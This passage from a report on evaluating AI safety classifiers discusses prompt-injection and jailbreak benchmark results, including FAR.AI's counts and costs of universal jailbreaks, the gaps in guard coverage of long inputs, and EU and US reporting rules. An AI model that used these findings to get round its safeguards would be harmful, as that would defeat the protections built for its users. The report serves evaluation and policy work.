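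Help Net Security reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, while 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Argon. The article doesn't give the number of attacks. There must have been at least 134, because one success in 133 would round to 0.8%. If Carbon faced only 134 independent attacks, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.2%, three times Argon's measured rate. With 3,000 attacks, the upper limit would be 0.1%.

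Measured success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 operating a computer, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 57% of the time with safeguards on, up from 14.3% for Opus 4.7. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of just 0.42% per attempt would produce that 57%. The same system could therefore be accurately reported as resisting over 99% of single attempts or as failing more than half the time when an attacker gets 200.

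### What an F1 score leaves open

Documents for guard models at least describe the classifier itself. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the guard's F1 scores on two public test sets, OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. The smaller version scores 79.9% on ToxicChat. OpenAI names the test sets, so readers can look up what they contain. Prompts in both are short on average, so these scores cover only the shortest length band.

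An F1 score can't be turned back into recall and a false positive rate. ToxicChat's test set has 5,083 prompts, of which about 7%, or 356, are unsafe. All three of these classifiers would have an F1 of 79.9% on it:

| Recall | Precision | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 18 | 152 |
| 80% | 80% | 72 | 72 |
| 69% | 95% | 111 | 13 |

The third classifier misses six times as many unsafe prompts as the first. The operator of a crisis service would probably want the first, but the operator of a general writing assistant might prefer the third.

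The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scores 79.3% on ToxicChat, slightly below the smaller one. It would close the gap by catching about four more unsafe prompts, so the result doesn't show that the smaller version is better. A confidence interval would make this clear.

### Two public scorecards

Scorecards let people compare products from different developers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests classifiers on their own. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, runs an AI Security Leaderboard that tests whole systems. This is how the two fill the main fields:

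| Field | Artificial Analysis | FAR.AI (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Guard models, a moderation service and two prompted language models | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, with their safeguards |
| Test items | 7,232 prompts from three public sets | 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks per model |
| Attacks | Those already in the public sets | Combinations of more than 60 published techniques |
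| A failure is | A wrong verdict on one prompt | An attack that works on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain |
| False alarms | Reported for each classifier | Not part of the count |

Artificial Analysis ranked classifiers on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. The prompts average about 38 words, based on the average lengths Chen and colleagues give for these sets, so the ranking applies to short typed messages. It could be badly wrong for long documents, since it includes WildGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which performed similarly on short texts in the *LongGuard* tests but very differently on long ones. Artificial Analysis also measured response times on a sample balanced by prompt length, so it could report accuracy by length from data it already has, although only over a narrow range of lengths.

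The comparison covers single prompts but not answers, even for guards that can check both. Artificial Analysis wants future benchmarks to include conversations, tool use, images and policies supplied by the operator, but it does not list long inputs.

The headline score averages the three sets' F1 scores with equal weight, so ToxicChat, which supplies 70% of the prompts, doesn't dominate the result. But F1 depends on the share of unsafe prompts, which differs between the sets. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on every set would have an F1 of 92% on WildGuardTest and XSTest but 70% on ToxicChat. Someone comparing the three scores could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier performs worse on real users' prompts. Artificial Analysis avoids this confusion by also charting recall against the share of safe content allowed, and readers can switch between datasets.

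Artificial Analysis also publishes the exact instructions it gave each classifier, which many developers do not do. The instructions show that the classifiers were not all applying the same rules. NVIDIA's template for one of its Nemotron guards lists 23 categories, including profanity and copyright. ShieldGemma is advertised as covering four, but Artificial Analysis gave it a single broader guideline that also covered cyberattacks, fraud and privacy. A low score for ShieldGemma might therefore mean that it is a weak classifier, or only that it was tested outside its intended range.

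The comparison has two possible conflicts of interest. Artificial Analysis ran it in partnership with NVIDIA, which made several of the guards compared, though Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. The Allen Institute made both WildGuard and WildGuardTest, which supplies a third of the headline score. Fomin's experiments with held-out datasets suggest that a guard may do better on test items that resemble its developer's other data.

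FAR.AI's results differ far more between systems. It found 448 attacks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro that met its definition of a universal jailbreak, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, while more than $14,200 of searching found none for the other two. FAR.AI warns that these costs assume the use of its own tools, so they are better for comparing systems than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

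The zero results are more informative because the same procedure broke Grok and Gemini. About 63 in 1,000 random attacks worked on Grok, and 18 in 1,000 worked on Gemini. If Fable were as weak as Gemini and the attacks were independent, the chance of all 1,000 failing would be less than one in 70 million.

That is good evidence that Fable resists these attacks better than Gemini does, but weaker evidence that no such attack works on Fable. If one random attack in 1,000 worked, FAR.AI would have had a 37% chance of missing it, while someone who tried 2,000 would have an 86% chance of finding one. The count also excludes attacks that worked on half or two thirds of the requests, so some harmful requests may have got through even though FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out more complex attacks that adapt as they go, which a determined attacker would use.

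The overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of attacks. If each attack counts once, 77% of the 500 expert-guided attacks and 6.3% of the 1,000 random ones worked on Grok, which is 30% of all 1,500. With 1,000 expert-guided attacks and 500 random ones, the share would have been about 53% with no change in the system. FAR.AI reports the two kinds separately, which lets readers see this.

The headline counts don't separate short attacks from long ones, or the classifiers' contribution from that of the model's training. They also don't include a false positive rate, so a system that refused every request would have had a perfect score. An operator could reasonably use the leaderboard to rule out the weakest systems, then test the rest on long inputs and on harmless ones before choosing.

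Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released new models since July, and FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release. The jailbreak problems OpenAI found in GPT-6.2 are a good reason not to assume that a new model will perform the same as its predecessor.

### Simple grades, secret tests and full disclosure

Few buyers will read a 217-page report, let alone compare three. A grade or a count of successful attacks lets them rule out the worst products quickly, and a poor public result may push a developer to improve. MLCommons, an industry consortium, took this approach with its AILuminate benchmark. The first full version, released in December 2024, gave each chatbot one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based on its responses to prompts that MLCommons kept secret.

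But a system can get a good grade despite a serious weakness. Suppose a test has 12,000 prompts, divided equally among 12 types of harm, and the top grade allows failures on 0.5% of them. All 60 permitted failures could be on a single type, giving it a failure rate of 6%. If only 60 of the prompts were long, a system could fail on every one of them and still get the top grade. A grader can prevent this and keep the simple scale by setting a minimum score for each type of harm and each length band, so that the grade reflects the worst result rather than the average.

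Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training on it, deliberately or not. Such training may be one reason the strongest guards in Young's tests missed far more of the new prompts than of the public ones. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain secret test sets and control access to them. But outsiders can't check a secret test for gaps, mislabelled items or an unbalanced choice of harms.

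The evaluator can publish much of what readers need without releasing the prompts. A table of item counts by length, number of turns, type of harm, language and type of attack shows the gaps in coverage, and a few retired prompts show what the items are like. An outside auditor could check the labels under a confidentiality agreement. Kaur thinks independent evaluators would be most useful for judging whether a test's design supports the developer's claim, rather than just running more tests.

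Publishing recall by length band carries a risk, because attackers may learn from it how long to make their inputs. For guard models that anyone can download, keeping the figures private gains little, since an attacker can measure them in an afternoon. For a closed system, the developer could publish the number of tests in each band immediately, share the error rates in confidence with auditors and large customers, and publish those rates once it has fixed the weakest band. Customers could see from the test counts whether anyone had tested the classifier on long documents, and attackers would learn little from them.

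## What regulators ask to be reported about coverage

None of the main EU, Californian or New York rules on AI requires developers to report recall by input length. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online platforms handle what their users post, comes closest to requiring the figures an evaluator needs. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation in a common format. The EU AI Act and the state laws require developers to describe risks and tests, but largely let them choose which figures to report.

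### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA applies to classifiers that decide whether posts, videos and comments break the law or a platform's rules. It applies to a chatbot's guard model only if the chatbot is part of a service the DSA covers.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the templates for the reports. Platforms must give separate figures for each type of moderation system, for example each classifier. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break the figures down by the 24 official EU languages. They must report every six months and keep the reports public for five years.

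Platforms must use a text field of up to 5,000 characters to explain how they calculated the figures and describe the inputs behind them. They could state the lengths of their test items there, but the templates don't require lengths, the number of test items or a confidence interval. A recall of 100% in Maltese could come from 10 violating posts, which would leave a miss rate of up to 26% possible, or from 10,000, which would leave one of up to 0.03% possible.

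The instructions ask for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". A platform can measure precision on its removals alone, but recall also depends on the harmful content that stayed up, so each platform has to decide which of that content to count.

### Figures from eight platforms

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports that used the templates, for July to December 2025. The reports give the first three columns of figures below. The last column is the share of violating items in the set each platform must have measured, if all three of its figures come from the same set. With accuracy $a$, precision $p$ and recall $r$, that share is

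$$b = \frac{1-a}{(1-r) + r(1-p)/p}$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
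| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The platforms report measurements of very different things in the same fields. Facebook's figures fit a set in which almost everything is harmless, while TikTok's fit one in which almost everything breaks the rules. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 88%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported. It may have used different samples for different figures, or averaged results from several classifiers.

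YouTube's 0.15% looks disastrous next to TikTok's 93.8%. In a million items like those its figures imply, about 10,800 would break the rules and automation would catch 16 of them. A classifier that never flagged anything would have practically the same accuracy, 98.9%. But YouTube may simply have counted more of the content that its systems left up, in which case a ranking by recall would penalise it for the more honest measurement. (YouTube gave ranges instead of single values, so the calculation is rough. Its separate report on advertisements gives a recall of 99.96%.)

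The language breakdowns were also inconsistent. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### Where TikTok's error rate comes from

TikTok's report for the second half of 2025 shows how much reported figures can depend on what is counted. According to Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes latest EU usage, enforcement data*, TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of automated decisions proved correct. These percentages are identical to the recall and precision it reported in the template. TikTok's reported recall therefore seems to be the share of *known* violations that automation handled alone. Reports for the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August and may use another method.

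The accuracy figure supports the same conclusion. Out of 1,000 items that fit all three figures, 964 would be violations, and automation would have caught 904 of them. The other 36 would be harmless, and automation would have wrongly acted on 22. TikTok can't be removing most harmless videos, because it removed only about 0.4% of the videos published worldwide from April to June 2026, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*. The measured set must therefore consist mainly of content that TikTok had already identified as violating.

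If so, a violation that no classifier, reviewer or user ever noticed doesn't count as a miss. For every 1,000 violations that TikTok found, automation handled 938. The true recall depends on how many more there were:

| Further violations that nobody found | True recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% |
| 250 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 47% |

The 97.6% raises a different problem, because TikTok may have confirmed decisions by having people review a sample or by counting appeals. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) treated the outcomes of user appeals as the relevant measure. That method would now give an apparent worldwide error rate of 3.3%, since TikTok removed 188.3 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and reinstated about 6.3 million after appeals. If only one in five wrongly removed videos led to a successful appeal, the true rate would be about 17%. Some of the reinstated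 videos may also have been removed in an earlier quarter.

Appeals can still reveal a change. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, reports that Meta's actions against adult content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful ones more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was blocking more legitimate material. Davy warns against calculating precision from appeals, since some groups of users appeal much more readily than others. Appeals against removals also can't reveal harmful content that the classifier let through.

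Users can also complain about content that a platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the centre, which settles such disputes under the DSA, accepts these cases. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article from the German news outlet Netzpolitik, reports that the centre disagreed with TikTok in 83% of the cases it reviewed where TikTok had left reported hate speech online. This shows that harmful content can stay up after someone has reported it, but the figure isn't TikTok's miss rate, because people bring cases they think they can win.

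TikTok's overall recall is nearly useless for assessing coverage of rare harms. Suppose automation misses all 1,000 violations of a rare kind. If users report all of them and known violations total 100 million, the misses lower recall by only 0.001 percentage points. Violations that nobody reports aren't counted, so they don't lower recall at all. Misses in long content can also go uncounted, since a reviewer may overlook one harmful sentence near the end of a long video, just as the classifier did. The templates allow separate rows for text, images, audio and video, but have none for length.

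Comparing TikTok's results over time is risky too. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.1% for the second half of 2024, when it proactively removed about 18 million pieces of content. A year later, the accuracy was 97.6% and the number removed was 112 million. TikTok may have changed what it counts, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that its classifiers got worse. Even the volume for one period is uncertain. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but submitted records of only 169 million to the Commission's public database.

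### The AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's accuracy duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing. The act doesn't list a chatbot's safety classifier as high-risk, so the duties apply to it only when it is part of a high-risk system. The developer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. In the technical documentation, the developer must also describe the main characteristics of the test data and the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. Input length could count as a main characteristic, but the act doesn't mention it. Regulators can demand the technical documentation, but the public can't.

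These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial tests. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply, and its safety chapter requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. This would be hard to claim for a safeguard tested only on 50-word prompts if the model accepts a million tokens. The code therefore gives regulators a good reason to ask about long inputs, though it doesn't prescribe a test of them.

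### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the act closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both laws impose their fullest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

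The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a transparency report with each new model. The report must list the model's languages and intended uses and summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, for example through expert-level help with a biological weapon.

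A classifier that blocks weapons requests is relevant because developers must explain in their frameworks how they reduce such risks and how they use outsiders to assess whether the measures work. A classifier for self-harm or ordinary fraud will usually fall outside the bill. Developers can meet the reporting duty with a system card, and the bill doesn't set a minimum number of tests. They also needn't report every serious miss, since a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions but leads to no harm isn't by itself a "critical safety incident" under the bill.

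The duties under state law may also change. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 presidential order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### Guidance from measurement institutes

Bodies that can't enforce their advice offer more useful guidance on test design. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on its draft AI 800-2 until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is voluntary and focuses on what language models can do. In a related document, AI 800-3, NIST describes statistical models for calculating the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

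In July 2026, a network of government institutes from nine countries and the EU published guidance for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators:

- define what they are measuring, state what they have left out, and measure its components separately
- use test conditions that resemble real use
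- calculate how many items they need, and report confidence intervals or similar measures
- consider worst-case results when assessing risk
- record whether safeguards were on and whether anyone tried to get past them

All of this would improve a test of a safety classifier, but the document excludes tests of safeguards, even automated ones. It also doesn't cover how to build new evaluations or interpret results, so it offers no guidance to an evaluator who finds that the public test sets contain no long inputs.

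The document suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but this split needs care when applied to classifiers. With 520 unsafe items, a 20% share leaves 104 for the final test. If the classifier caught all 104, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 2.8%, compared with 0.57% if it caught all 520. The document adds that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. For rare harms, an evaluator should first decide how many items the final test needs, then tune on the rest.

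This is how the seven sets of rules and guidance compare:

| | Covers safety classifiers? | Binding? | Input range | Results by subgroup | Rare cases | Sample size or uncertainty | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Those that moderate users' posts | Yes | Description of inputs, no lengths | By classifier, and by language for the largest platforms | No | No | Yes |
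| AI Act, high-risk systems | As part of such a system | Yes, once the duties apply | Main characteristics of test data | Groups of people | No set test | No | Mostly not |
| Code of practice | As a safeguard | No | Through external validity | Left to the developer | Systemic risks | Left to the developer | Summaries at most |
| SB 53 | As a safeguard | Yes | Languages and uses only | No | Catastrophic risks | No | Summaries |
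| RAISE Act | As a safeguard | From January 2027 | Languages and uses only | No | Catastrophic risks | No | Summaries |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Not directly | No | Realistic conditions advised | Not required | Not required | Advised | Not required |
| International network | Excluded | No | Advised | Advised for components | Worst-case results advised | Advised | Not required |

### Detailed or flexible rules

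Davy, a former data scientist at the design company Canva, thinks it is a mistake to fix metrics in legislation because a legislature can't keep up with how often companies revise them. Companies do this as they find cases that the old definitions handle badly. The implementing regulation names precision and recall, so Davy is only partly right that it didn't address how metrics are defined. But it doesn't specify which items to measure them on, which lets TikTok and YouTube report recalls of 93.8% and 0.15% in the same field.

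Flexible rules can produce reports that are hard to compare. Under the New York law, one developer could publish miss counts for every input length and another could summarise its tests in a paragraph, and both might comply. The common DSA format at least made problems in the reports visible. Trujillo and colleagues could compare the platforms with a computer program, and simple arithmetic shows that Snapchat's figures are inconsistent.

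The best compromise is probably for regulators to require counts of tests and errors in each length band, as in the short reporting template for developers, but leave the test design open. Developers would choose the items and explain where they came from. They could choose easy items, so an outsider would need to inspect a sample. New York wouldn't need a new law for this, because the RAISE Act allows the responsible office to consider additional reporting requirements. The EU could revise its templates without amending the DSA.

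Platforms already have part of what they need to count the violations their classifiers miss. The DSA templates require a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as the share of all views that go to it. A platform that estimates this by having people label a random sample of viewed posts can also check which violations in the sample its classifier missed. Counting misses for rare harms would require the enriched sampling that Pinterest uses.

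### What to keep from attackers

A regulator that requires developers to report recall by input length must also decide who can see the results. The New York bill lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. A developer could therefore publish how many long inputs it tested but redact the miss rate.

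Redaction is acceptable only if someone independent can see the original. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, found that X had blacked out many of the moderation figures in its DSA risk report, and that no platform was fully open about its data and calculations. The DSA requires independent audits, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the risk reports and audits measure companies against the risks listed in the law and don't establish whether users are safe. In New York, developers regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their *internal* use of models, so the summaries needn't include the error rates of a classifier that protects a public-facing service.

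A regulator could also run its own test on items that developers never see. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST has started a program that tests models on hidden data, beginning with models that process both images and text. A similar test for safety classifiers could include long documents and rare harms.
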